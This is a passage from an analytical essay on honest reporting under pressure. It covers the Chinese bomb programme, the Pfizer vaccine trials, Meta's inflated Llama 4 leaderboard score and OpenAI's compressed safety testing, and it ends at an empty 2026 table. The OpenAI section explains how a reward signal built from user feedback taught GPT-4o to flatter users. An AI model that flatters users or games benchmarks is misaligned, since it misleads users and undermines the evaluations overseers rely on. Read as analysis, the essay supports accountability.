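The Leap hurt the programme too. The museum's history says research at the main weapons base, in Qinghai, slowed drastically, and mentions an order to make Soviet equipment "more Chinese". More than 7,000 conscripted peasants helped build the base, according to the historians John Wilson Lewis and Xue Litai, quoted in Rukor's *Conflict Minerals of Tibet*. The builders worked at an altitude of over 3,000 metres, many of them lived in tents, and grain ran short. The base sent 1,500 staff to farm, herd and fish, and the Centre found soybeans and meat for the rest.

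*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* reports that many members of the programme were starving to death, and that the Party had labelled 30 per cent of Peking University's physics graduates as rightists and sent them to the countryside. In 1961 some officials questioned whether the country could afford to continue the programme. Mao insisted that it must, even if the Chinese had to pawn their trousers.

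According to the official history, the base still lacked designs for some of its most important laboratories at the end of 1962, though the same history maintains that the project never stopped moving forward.

### How Nie ran the programme

The political scientist Jacques Hymans attributes China's success largely to what he calls professional autonomy. As *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* summarises his argument, Nie assumed that scientists knew best how to do their daily work, and he concentrated on managing the programme as a whole. He later wrote this principle into the "Fourteen Articles on Scientific Work". Liu Shaoqi and Zhou Enlai helped shield the programme from Mao's campaigns. The navy's missile programme had weaker protection and suffered more. Some of the praise for the Fourteen Articles comes from Nie's own memoirs, so it deserves less weight.

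Reed and his co-author Danny Stillman write that Mao wanted the bomb built carefully, one step at a time, without the arbitrary deadlines and frantic bursts of work common in Soviet industry. But the official history describes a rushed programme. In 1960 the people calculating how the bomb would behave worked in shifts around the clock on desk calculators, and almost every later stage was rushed too.

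But the scientists had a say in the schedule. In September 1962 the ministry responsible for the bomb proposed testing it within two years. The weapons institute in Beijing discussed this for a week, then replied with a list of the buildings, people and equipment it would need. It said it could be ready in 21 months if it got them. The authorities then transferred about 126 more specialists to the project. Like Mao's metallurgy minister, who agreed to double steel output in 1958, the institute said yes, but it attached conditions that its superiors could check and meet.

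The dates weaken the comparison with the grain reports. Work on the bomb's design began in earnest only in 1960, after Deng Xiaoping approved the transfer of 105 senior specialists that January, according to Zhang Suochun's essay on the mathematician Qin Yuanxun. The Fourteen Articles date from 1961, and the most important tests took place in 1963 and 1964. By then the Leap was over and Party leaders had admitted that the harvest figures were false, so nobody knows what the same scientists would have reported in the autumn of 1958.

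### Testing the bomb in pieces

China chose an implosion bomb, in which a shell of ordinary explosives surrounds enriched uranium. The uranium cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction until the shell goes off on all sides at almost the same instant and squeezes it. If the squeeze is uneven, the bomb may fail. Engineers can study the squeeze using another metal in place of the scarce enriched uranium.

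The scientists first calculated by hand how the material would compress. The physicist Zhou Guangzhao then checked the answer by a different method, starting from the most work the explosive could do. A third group ran the problem on one of the country's few computers and got the same result. A series of experiments followed.

| Date | What they tested |
|---|---|
| By the end of 1962 | Explosive components, the control system and the flight of a bomb casing, separately |
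| First half of 1963 | Parts of the explosive assembly, at reduced scale |
| 20 November 1963 | The whole implosion at reduced scale, without its uranium core |
| 6 June 1964 | A full-size bomb without nuclear material |
| June 1964 | Whether the uranium parts would stay safely below the point of a runaway reaction |
| 16 October 1964 | The complete bomb |

Each stage depended on the one before, so a false report was likely to come to light within months. If someone had exaggerated the quality of the explosives in spring, they would have misfired in summer. A failed detonator was also harder to excuse than missing grain, which officials could blame on peasants.

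China was also able to repeat its first success. It tested the principle of a hydrogen bomb on 28 December 1966, two years and two months after its first atomic test, and a full hydrogen bomb the following June. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Liu Jie, the minister in charge, had decided that theoretical work on the hydrogen bomb could not wait for the atomic bomb to succeed.

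### The uranium drive of 1958

At least one Leap-style campaign may have helped, though it is hard to tell how much. In 1958 the government called on ordinary people to find uranium, dig it up and refine it with simple equipment. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, credits that year's uranium work with bringing the first test forward by exactly 365 days. It doesn't say which schedule it is using, and Mao's ten years would have run until 1968. It also says the miners produced tonnes of uranium tetrafluoride in 1958, but the official history says preparations for a small plant to make it began in October 1960.

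Small uranium refineries may still have helped the programme. The enrichment plant ran on uranium hexafluoride, a gas that the Soviet Union had agreed to supply. When the supply fell through, the Chinese had to make their own, starting from a crude uranium concentrate of the kind that small refineries could produce.

More evidence survives about the wider campaign to find minerals of every sort. He Changgong, a deputy geology minister, told officials in September 1958 that 700,000 to 800,000 people in Zhejiang had gone into the mountains and reported more than 5,000 sites. He said inspectors had checked about 1,500 of them and judged nearly 200 to be valuable. Even the figure of 200 may be too high, because he was speaking at the height of the Leap and mocked experts who had doubted that certain places had any ore.

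A success rate of about one in eight is respectable for a search, though it would be terrible for harvest reports. A villager who brings in an odd-looking rock gives a geologist somewhere to look, and if the rock is worthless, the geologist has lost a day. The campaign worked to the extent that specialists followed up on the finds. According to a contemporary review of the campaign, *全党全民办地质的几点基本经验*, people nationwide claimed to have found more than 160,000 sites in 1958. Inspectors had checked just over 30,000 of them, leaving more than four-fifths unverified.

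### Is a bomb harder to fake than a harvest?

Outsiders could certainly check the bomb programme's final result. American instruments detected the explosion in 1964, and the debris showed that the bomb had used uranium, although American analysts had expected plutonium. The Americans had no reason to flatter Beijing. Mao asked for confirmation three times before he let Zhou Enlai announce the result. No foreign government could check a harvest this way, because farmers had grown it in hundreds of thousands of villages and people were already eating it.

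This probably explains much of why the announcement was honest, but it doesn't explain why reports were accurate in the years before it. A weapons programme can report steady progress for a decade and then produce nothing. The bomb project could easily have done so if its managers had accepted reports that the detonators were good and the uranium was pure without testing either.

Steel is also easy to test, yet in 1958 the government counted the native steel towards its target and removed it from the total only eight months later. An easy test does little good if people count the product before testing it. At the weapons institute, the parts had to work before the next stage could begin.

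### How the vaccine trials worked

President Trump's administration announced Operation Warp Speed in May 2020. The programme paid companies to develop vaccines and to start manufacturing them before anyone knew whether they worked. This saved months without shortening the trials, but if a vaccine failed, the government would have wasted its money on useless doses.

Pfizer, which developed its vaccine with the German company BioNTech, took no research money from the programme, but the government had agreed to pay it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses. Trump repeatedly suggested that a vaccine might be ready by the election on 3 November. Both the company and the government therefore had strong reasons to want a good result quickly.

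Pfizer's main trial randomly assigned 43,548 volunteers at 152 sites to two groups, according to *From Bench to the Clinic*, a review of the vaccine research. One group received two injections of vaccine, three weeks apart, and the other received two injections of salt water as a placebo. *RNA-Based COVID-19 vaccine candidates with clinical phase trials in progress* reports that 21,720 people received the vaccine and 21,728 the placebo. The trial was "observer-blinded", which means that the volunteers and the staff who assessed their health did not know who had received the vaccine.

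A doctor who badly wants the vaccine to work might be slower to test a vaccinated patient with a slight cough, perhaps without realising it. Blinding prevents this, because she cannot favour either group if she doesn't know who is vaccinated. Unlike the village officials in Linzhang, who knew which harvest figures would please their superiors, the people recording Covid-19 cases did not know which test results would please Pfizer.

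From a week after the second injection, 8 people in the vaccine group fell ill with Covid-19, compared with 162 in the placebo group. The groups were almost the same size, so the vaccine's efficacy was about 1 − 8/162, or 95 per cent. *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines*, a paper by German and Austrian allergy societies, gives the range of uncertainty as 90.3 to 97.6 per cent. If the vaccine had done nothing, each of the 170 cases would have been about equally likely to fall in either group, and the chance of eight or fewer falling in the vaccine group would have been less than one in a trillion trillion trillion.

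While a trial is running, a data monitoring board checks the results in case the vaccine is harmful or obviously works. The board is a small group of outside specialists who can see which volunteers received the vaccine. They review the results when the number of Covid cases in the trial reaches totals fixed in advance, and tell the company whether to stop or carry on. The company usually pays them, but their fee does not depend on what they find. Pfizer had planned a first review after 32 cases, which some scientists thought was too few, but dropped it after talks with the regulator. By the time the board met in November, there were 94 cases. Pfizer announced the positive result on 9 November, six days after the election, and Trump accused the company and the regulator of holding it back.

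### The two-month rule

That regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had already made a pre-election vaccine very unlikely. In October it told companies that it would expect safety data on half of the volunteers for at least two months after their last injection. Most serious side effects of vaccines show up within about six weeks.

Pfizer's trial had begun on 27 July. It could have met the rule by 3 November only if half the volunteers had received their first injection by about 13 August, which was impossible for a trial of that size. The White House held up the guidance for about two weeks. On 6 October the FDA published the rule anyway, in a briefing for its outside advisers, and the White House stopped blocking the guidance. Trump complained publicly that the rule was a political attack on him.

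Waiting did harm, because Covid-19 was killing more than a thousand Americans a day by mid-November. But the delay appears to have been short. Pfizer had enough safety data to apply for authorisation on 20 November, eleven days after its first efficacy result. FDA staff then analysed the data themselves, and the agency authorised the vaccine on 11 December, the day after a public meeting of its advisers.

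The result held up outside the trial. *Comprehensive Highlights of the Universal Efforts towards the Development of COVID-19 Vaccine* reports that fully vaccinated people in a mass-vaccination campaign had 94 per cent fewer symptomatic infections. This evidence is weaker than the trial's because people were not randomly assigned to groups, but it comes from ordinary use.

The trial was less informative about how long protection would last. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* notes that a long blinded comparison became impossible once the vaccine was shown to work, because volunteers in the placebo group could then have it too. Protection against infection later faded, and new variants weakened it further. The 95 per cent figure was accurate for the first few months, but anyone who quoted it as permanent was overstating it.

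### The missed delivery target

Operation Warp Speed did much worse at predicting its own deliveries. In the autumn, officials talked about vaccinating 20 million Americans by the end of December. By 31 December, about 2.8 million had received a first dose, 14 per cent of the goal.

No monitoring board had examined that forecast before officials announced it. If political pressure distorted anything in the programme, it was probably the forecast. But a wrong forecast is different from a false report, and the government did not pretend to have met the target. Pretending would have been hard, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published the number of vaccinations, and state governments and hospitals knew how many doses they had received. Moncef Slaoui, the programme's chief scientific adviser, admitted that the number of vaccinations was lower than he had hoped, the kind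 of admission for which a Chinese official could lose his post in 1959.

### Verification and speed

Both programmes were extremely fast, which supports the argument that verification matters more than speed. They saved time by doing things in parallel and accepting some waste, not by skipping the tests that would show whether the product worked. The American government bought doses it might have had to throw away. The Chinese built small, makeshift uranium plants while the proper ones were still under construction, and called this "riding a donkey in search of a horse".

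Operation Warp Speed had more independent checks than the bomb programme. The FDA could refuse a vaccine, and its staff would keep their jobs if they did. The Chinese scientists mostly checked each other's work, and all of them depended on Nie and ultimately on Mao. Until foreigners could detect the explosion, the bomb programme had no strictly independent check. Its success suggests that internal checks can be enough when later work depends on earlier results and managers want to hear about faults. But some intermediate reports may have been false and left out of the official history.

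These two successes refute the claim that pressure always produces false reports, but they don't show that verification made the difference, because both programmes also had plenty of money, excellent scientists, powerful protectors and a single product to deliver. The Leap asked tens of millions of people, few of them with any training, to do dozens of things at once. Even a government willing to listen might have found it impossible to verify all of that in 1958.

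These programmes are also a biased sample, because people study them for having worked. The bias is less serious for the vaccines, since companies announced failures as well. In December 2020 Sanofi and GSK disclosed that their vaccine, which Operation Warp Speed was funding, had produced too weak an immune response in older people, and they postponed it. This disclosure is better evidence of honest reporting than Pfizer's announcement of success, because the result was bad for the companies reporting it.

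Secret weapons programmes rarely make such announcements. Even for China's success, historians rely heavily on what the government chose to release. The China Project's *The story of China's first atomic bomb* calls Lewis and Xue's *China Builds the Bomb* (1988) the main English source, and Publishers Weekly quotes the two as surprised by how much the Chinese had chosen to publish. A government whose bomb never worked has little reason to publish anything about it. Outsiders learned the details of Iraq's failed programme mainly because Iraq lost a war in 1991 and had to let inspectors in.

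## Meta's Llama 4 and the inflated leaderboard score

The bomb project and the vaccine trials produced accurate reports under heavy pressure. Meta, the owner of Facebook, was also under pressure when it released two AI models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, on 5 April 2025, but it did not report Maverick's performance accurately. It advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, a public leaderboard, enough for second place behind a Google model. That score came from a different version of Maverick, which Meta had tuned to please the leaderboard's voters and had not released. A week later, the version people could download ranked 32nd.

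### How votes become a score

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, began in 2023. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Counting wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that LMArena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula also used to rank players in sports and online games.

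The formula gives each model a strength, written π, and the probability that model A beats model B is

π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)).

LMArena estimates the strength of each model by finding the values that best fit all the votes. Suppose model A wins three-quarters of its contests with model B, and B wins two-thirds of its contests with model C. A is then three times as strong as B and six times as strong as C, so it should beat C six times out of seven, even if voters have never compared the two directly.

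LMArena converts these strengths to a scale like the one for chess ratings, on which a model ten times as strong as another scores 400 points higher. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 per cent of the time, and one with a 20-point lead about 53 per cent, an advantage few users would notice.

### The version that nobody could download

Meta's launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), credited the score to an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. The label was accurate, but many users assumed the score belonged to the public release, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The wording encouraged this assumption because Meta cited the score in a sentence praising the performance and cost of Maverick itself.

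By Monday, users were pointing out that Llama 4 behaved differently on the leaderboard. Nathan Lambert, a former Meta researcher, found the explanation in Meta's announcement and called the results "fake" in Interconnects' *Llama 4*. The score was an overstatement because Meta used it to promote a model that had not received it, but "fake" goes too far, since real people had cast the votes.

LMArena said on 8 April that Meta should have made it clearer that the version it tested was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests, promised to test the public version and began rewriting its rules. AINews reports that a Meta spokesperson described the model as a "chat optimized version we experimented with".

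In the published contests, the tuned version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emojis. When LMArena adjusted its scores statistically for length and formatting, the tuned version fell from second place to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Fifth is still far above 32nd, so either the adjustment did not account for much of what voters liked or the tuning had changed more than style.

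The low rank probably made the public version look worse than it was. The Decoder noted that the gaps between scores were often tiny and that some widely used Anthropic models ranked below older, less popular ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines several tests into one index, gave Maverick 49 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet but behind a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which scored 53. Independent testers make mistakes too. Artificial Analysis had been marking some correct answers wrong because of how the models phrased them, and when it fixed this, Scout's score rose from 36 to 43.

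### The rumour about test questions

The same weekend, an anonymous post on a Chinese-language forum, apparently by a Meta researcher, made the more serious allegation that managers had suggested mixing benchmark questions into the model's training. A model trained this way can score well by memorising the answers. The poster, quoted in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, also mentioned a deadline at the end of April and had heard that a Meta vice-president had resigned over the practice.

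This is a rumour, and parts of it look doubtful. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of research, had announced her departure the week before. But she worked in a separate research organisation, thanked her managers warmly and helped promote Llama 4, according to VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, the head of Meta's generative AI group, denied the accusation, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He thought people were seeing uneven quality because Meta had released the models "as soon as they were ready" and other companies had not yet set them up properly. Outsiders can't easily check his denial, because Meta published the models but not their training data. His denial also doesn't address the complaint about LMArena, since a company can tune a model to please voters without training it on test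 questions.

### What is known about the pressure

There is better evidence about the pressure on the team. The day before the launch, Huang's *Meta Nears Release of New AI Model After Performance Hiccups*, published on the technology news site The Information, cited two people familiar with the matter who said that Meta had postponed Llama 4 at least twice. One reason was that it had done worse than Meta hoped on benchmarks, particularly in reasoning and mathematics. According to a summary of the same reporting in Android Central's *Meta's Llama 4 model is running behind schedule*, Meta came under more pressure after DeepSeek's startling arrival. *Meta releases new AI model Llama 4*, by Jaiswal (2025) for Reuters, reported that Meta was also planning to spend up to $65 billion that year on AI infrastructure while investors pressed big technology companies for returns.

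Meta had already postponed Llama 4 at least twice, which makes it less clear that a deadline forced the company to cheat. But each delay also gave its rivals more time and put the team under more pressure to show good results.

In January 2026 the Financial Times published *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, Heikkilä's interview with Meta's departing chief AI scientist. LeCun told her that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit", and Heikkilä writes that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. According to LeCun, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had pressed the generative AI group to work faster, and communication had broken down. LeCun said Zuckerberg then "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole group.

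LeCun did not lead that group. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that he had said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. He was also leaving to start a company based on a different approach to AI, so he had reasons to criticise Llama. His main claim is still credible, because Meta's announcement and LMArena's statement already supported it. His account of Zuckerberg's reaction is harder to interpret, because Zuckerberg may have been angry about the fudging, the model's poor reception, or both.

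### Private tests on the leaderboard

Three weeks after the launch, Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had been testing many other models on LMArena. The leaderboard let companies enter unreleased models under false names and did not require them to publish every score. Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected contests from the site and identified the anonymous models by asking each one who had made it. They counted 27 from Meta, all in the month before Llama 4, as well as 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 models on LMArena's image leaderboard, for a total of 43.

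Models sometimes give the wrong answer about who made them, so these counts are approximate. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that every company could test as many models as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. Singh and colleagues could not see the private models' scores, so they could not show how Meta had chosen the one it advertised.

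### Why the best of many scores is too high

A company that tests many models and publishes only the best score tends to overstate how good that model is, even if all the models are identical. Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them.

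A margin of 20 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10. Suppose a company enters several copies of a model whose true score is 1200, and chance moves each score up or down along a bell curve with that standard deviation. The table shows the average result if the company publishes only the highest score.

| Copies tested | Average published score | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 | 0 |
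| 2 | 1206 | 6 |
| 10 | 1215 | 15 |
| 27 | 1220 | 20 |
| 50 | 1222 | 22 |

LMArena argued that the effect is small, estimating that 50 tests with 3,000 votes would inflate a score by about 11 points and that the inflation would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. This estimate is compatible with the table, because four times as many votes would halve the noise and reduce the overstatement from 22 points to 11. LMArena also objected that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. They were, but a company that published only the score of 1069 would still have gained from the noise.

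Singh and colleagues' own simulation gave a larger gain, about 50 points from testing 20 variants. (A summary in their paper gives 100 points from only 10 variants, which doesn't match.) With noise of 10 points, picking the best score from 20 identical copies would gain only about 19 points, so most of the 50 would have to come from real differences between the variants. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, one scored 1059 and the other 1097, with nine models in between. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical reply, the organisers object that the simulation doesn't separate lucky scores from better models. They argue that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job.

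This is a good defence of private testing if the company then releases the winner, which Meta did not do. New votes could have corrected any luck in the tuned version's score, but they would not have measured the version people were downloading.

Luck probably explains little of the drop from second to 32nd. In the Cohere tests, gaps of 17 and 38 points corresponded to differences of five and ten places. At that rate, the 20 points a company might gain by testing 27 identical copies would explain five or six of the 30 places, and the tuning must account for most of the rest.

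Private testing also lets companies collect the questions that voters ask. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, taking 0, 30 and 70 per cent of the training examples from leaderboard contests. On 500 difficult questions from the leaderboard, the three versions beat an older Llama model 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 per cent of the time. On MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, they scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent. Training on the contests made the model better at the leaderboard's questions without making it more knowledgeable, so the improvement was fragile. LMArena objected that an AI model had judged the answers, whereas people vote on the real leaderboard.

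Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score and limit each company to a few private models at a time, perhaps three. LMArena instead planned to mark some scores as "provisional". If a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, the mark would stay until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes.

### Choosing which benchmarks to publish

Companies can also choose which benchmark results to publish. Suppose two models are equally good and, by chance, each scores higher on 10 of 20 tests. If each company publishes only the 10 tests on which its own model scored higher, both can show their model ahead on every published test without reporting a false score.

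*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The developers highlighted 231 benchmarks, of which 63.2 per cent were used by only one developer and 38.5 per cent appeared in only one release. Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use benchmarks largely to tell a story of progress, which makes it hard to compare models.

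These figures do not prove that companies hid bad results, because some benchmarks test specialised skills that only a few models have, and the study left out the technical documents in which developers often report more. But critics of benchmarks often complain about commercial pressure. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 publications and found gaming and misaligned incentives among the recurring problems. They chose publications that criticised benchmarks, so their review cannot show how common gaming is.

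Llama 4 shows how much the choice of test can matter. Meta advertised that Scout could take in 10 million tokens at once (a token is a word or part of a word), although it had trained the model on no more than 256,000 at a time. It supported the claim partly with a test in which the model has to find a small piece of information hidden in a long text. Fiction.live, a storytelling site, tested whether models could follow the plot of a long story. At 120,000 tokens, Scout answered 15.6 per cent of the questions correctly, Maverick 28.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 90.6 per cent. Scout may well have been able to find a sentence in a very long text, but readers could easily have taken Meta's claim to mean that it could understand the whole text.

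### What outsiders could check

Outsiders discovered the problem with Maverick's score within two days because they could download the model and compare its answers with those on the leaderboard. Nobody outside the commune could check the record harvest claims of 1958 in a similar way. The private tests took longer to expose. In November 2024, Cohere's researchers first asked LMArena how it treated different companies' models. They published their findings about five months later, after collecting much of the data themselves.

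At the launch, Meta previewed Behemoth, a much larger Llama 4 model that was still training. Meta said Behemoth beat leading rivals on several mathematics and science benchmarks, but outsiders could not download the model to verify this. In May, Nusca (2025), in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, relayed a report that Meta had postponed the model until at least the autumn because engineers were struggling to improve it substantially.

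*Life After Llama* reports that Meta released its next model, Muse Spark, about a year after Llama 4 and kept it closed. Outsiders can still test a closed model by sending it questions, but because it runs on the company's computers, they have to trust the company about which version they are testing.

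## OpenAI's release deadlines and safety testing, 2024–2026

Since 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, have accused it of rushing safety tests to meet release dates. These complaints are harder to check than the one about Meta because they mostly concern what happened inside the company before a launch. Anyone could download Meta's model and discover that the advertised score belonged to a different version.

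For each launch, it helps to ask separately whether OpenAI shortened the testing, whether it misreported anything, and whether the product proved fragile. A company could test a model for only a week, describe the testing honestly and release a product that works well, or it could test for six months and misreport the results. The evidence consists of testimony, much of it anonymous, and OpenAI's documents about itself. Neither is an independent check, though a company's admission of a mistake deserves more trust than its self-praise.

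### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Two months later the Washington Post, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, reported that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed through a new testing protocol, meant to stop the model from causing catastrophic harm, to meet a launch date that the company's leaders had already set. A year earlier, OpenAI had promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously for dangers such as teaching users to build biological weapons.

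The Post relied on three people who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, the tests took just one week, and one of the three said "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. The party is weak evidence, since a company can cancel one, but the fixed launch date is more worrying. When China's leaders proposed a date for the first atomic test, the weapons institute could at least reply with a list of what it needed to be ready by then.

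Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* reports that OpenAI's spokesman acknowledged that GPT-4o's launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners. Both statements are consistent with a one-week test.

In the *GPT-4o System Card*, its safety report on the model, OpenAI wrote that more than 100 outside "red teamers", people who try to make a model misbehave, spoke 45 languages between them and worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024. Their work started about ten weeks before the launch and continued until about six weeks after it.

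That doesn't refute the anonymous employees, who were talking about the company's own protocol for catastrophic risks. We can't tell from ten weeks of work by outsiders how long the staff had for theirs. Some of the testing in the six weeks after the launch may have been for the new voice mode, which OpenAI had not yet released, but users already had the text model, with any faults the red teamers found in it during those weeks.

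OpenAI probably did shorten one important part of the testing, though the evidence is testimony. The three sources accused the company of haste but did not allege that it invented results. No known catastrophe of the kind the protocol covered followed the launch, but this is only mildly reassuring, because a model from 2024 may have been too weak to cause one however badly OpenAI tested it.

### From months to days

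In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that shortened safety testing had become routine at OpenAI. The company had cut the time for testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and sometimes less than a week for newer models. One person testing a model at the time called this "reckless" and thought the company should be getting more cautious.

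Some of the reduction could be harmless. A computer can put thousands of standard questions to a model overnight, and a team testing its tenth model has already written most of them. But automation helps less in finding unfamiliar dangers. A chemist testing whether a model can be tricked into helping with a weapon may need weeks to find a trick that works, and may miss it if she has only a few days.

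When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling severe risks. OpenAI had published the update within days of the Financial Times article. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the new version no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. It also let OpenAI adjust its requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

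The claim that OpenAI's testing time fell from months to days still rests on testimony. In its reply, OpenAI listed the risks it will test for but did not say how many days its testers get, so the reply did little to rebut the claim.

A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". If this one person's recollection is accurate, OpenAI could have broken a promise without anyone falsifying a report, because few employees knew enough to notice.

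### The update that flattered people

On 24 April 2025, two weeks after the Financial Times story, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, recalled criticising that explanation as "relatively thin". He was delighted with the second, which he compared to the reports engineers write after a system failure.

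The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is the most useful document in this history because the company used it to describe its own mistake in detail. ("Sycophancy" is the usual term for a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.)

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, OpenAI scores them using several "reward signals", and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It later concluded that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

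An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer earns 8 points from the main signal and 4 from users, while a flattering answer earns 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 5.8. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7 to 6, and the model learns to flatter even though nobody decided to reward flattery.

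This resembles Prendergast's yes-man problem, with users in place of the boss. People who press the thumbs-up button know whether they liked an answer but often cannot tell if it is correct.

OpenAI put the update through its normal checks before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of tasks in mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
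| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics like suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model felt to talk to | Some testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test | Whether a small group of real users preferred the new version | They seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured flattery. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time but had not turned it into a test that a model had to pass. The experienced testers were mostly worried about a change in tone and style, and did not mention flattery. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good test results and launched the model because users in the A/B test had liked it. The company later wrote that this "was the wrong call."

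A bigger A/B test would have made the mistake worse. People tend to like flattery, so a larger sample would have shown that preference with more confidence and made the testers' doubts look even weaker.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

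The product was clearly fragile, since it did well in the tests and failed within three days of ordinary use. The evidence on the other two questions is weaker. OpenAI's account mentions no deadline or skipped test, so this episode doesn't show that the company shortened its testing. An extra month would have helped only if someone had spent it looking for flattery. Still, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in about a year, and teams working at that pace may put off building a new test.

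OpenAI's misreporting consisted of omissions. The company admitted that it had not announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information. Within the company, information seems to have travelled reasonably well. The officials of 1958 kept bad news from their superiors, whereas the testers' doubts reached the decision-makers, who gave them too little weight.

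No outsider has confirmed the list of tests, but OpenAI had little reason to invent a story in which it launched despite its own staff noticing a problem. It had previously used its tests for deception and hallucination (making up facts) more to track progress than to stop a launch. It promised that from then on such faults could block a release even when the A/B tests looked good.

### Code red

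On 1 December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in a memo to employees. Google had just released Gemini 3, a model that topped industry leaderboards, and Altman wrote that this was "a critical time for ChatGPT", according to Fortune (2025), citing The Information. Google had declared a code red over ChatGPT three years earlier. Altman wanted a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and was delaying other projects to make room for it, according to people familiar with the memo cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025).

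OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.2, ten days later, on December 11. Sources told The Verge that the company had planned the launch for later in the month and then moved it forward to the 9th (Sun, 2025). Garner (2025) writes in *When Speed Beats Perfection* that some employees reportedly wanted more time and that their superiors overruled them. His article is second-hand commentary, however, and does not establish whether the employees were worried about safety or wanted a better product.

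Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that GPT-5.2 was not a direct result of the code red (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). She was almost certainly right that the code red memo did not produce the model, because no company builds a frontier model in ten days. But the memo could easily have changed the release date, and her answer does not rule that out.

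GPT-5.2 did well in outside tests. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports that it scored 62 on a coding index from Artificial Analysis, level with Gemini 3 Pro and two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. On a 2025 mathematics competition it scored 99 per cent, against 96 per cent for Gemini, a lead of about one problem because the competition has only 30.

GPT-5.2 therefore looks like a rushed launch of a sound product. The evidence that OpenAI hurried is reasonably good, although it comes from leaks. No comparable evidence shows that the company dropped safety tests to do so or published false scores. The code red doesn't prove poor safety, because OpenAI may have saved the days by spending less time on polishing the product or preparing the launch, rather than on testing.

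### The model OpenAI did not release

In 2026 OpenAI began to face pressure to slow down as well as to move fast. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reasons to keep releasing impressive models. But OpenAI's models had started causing serious trouble during testing.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
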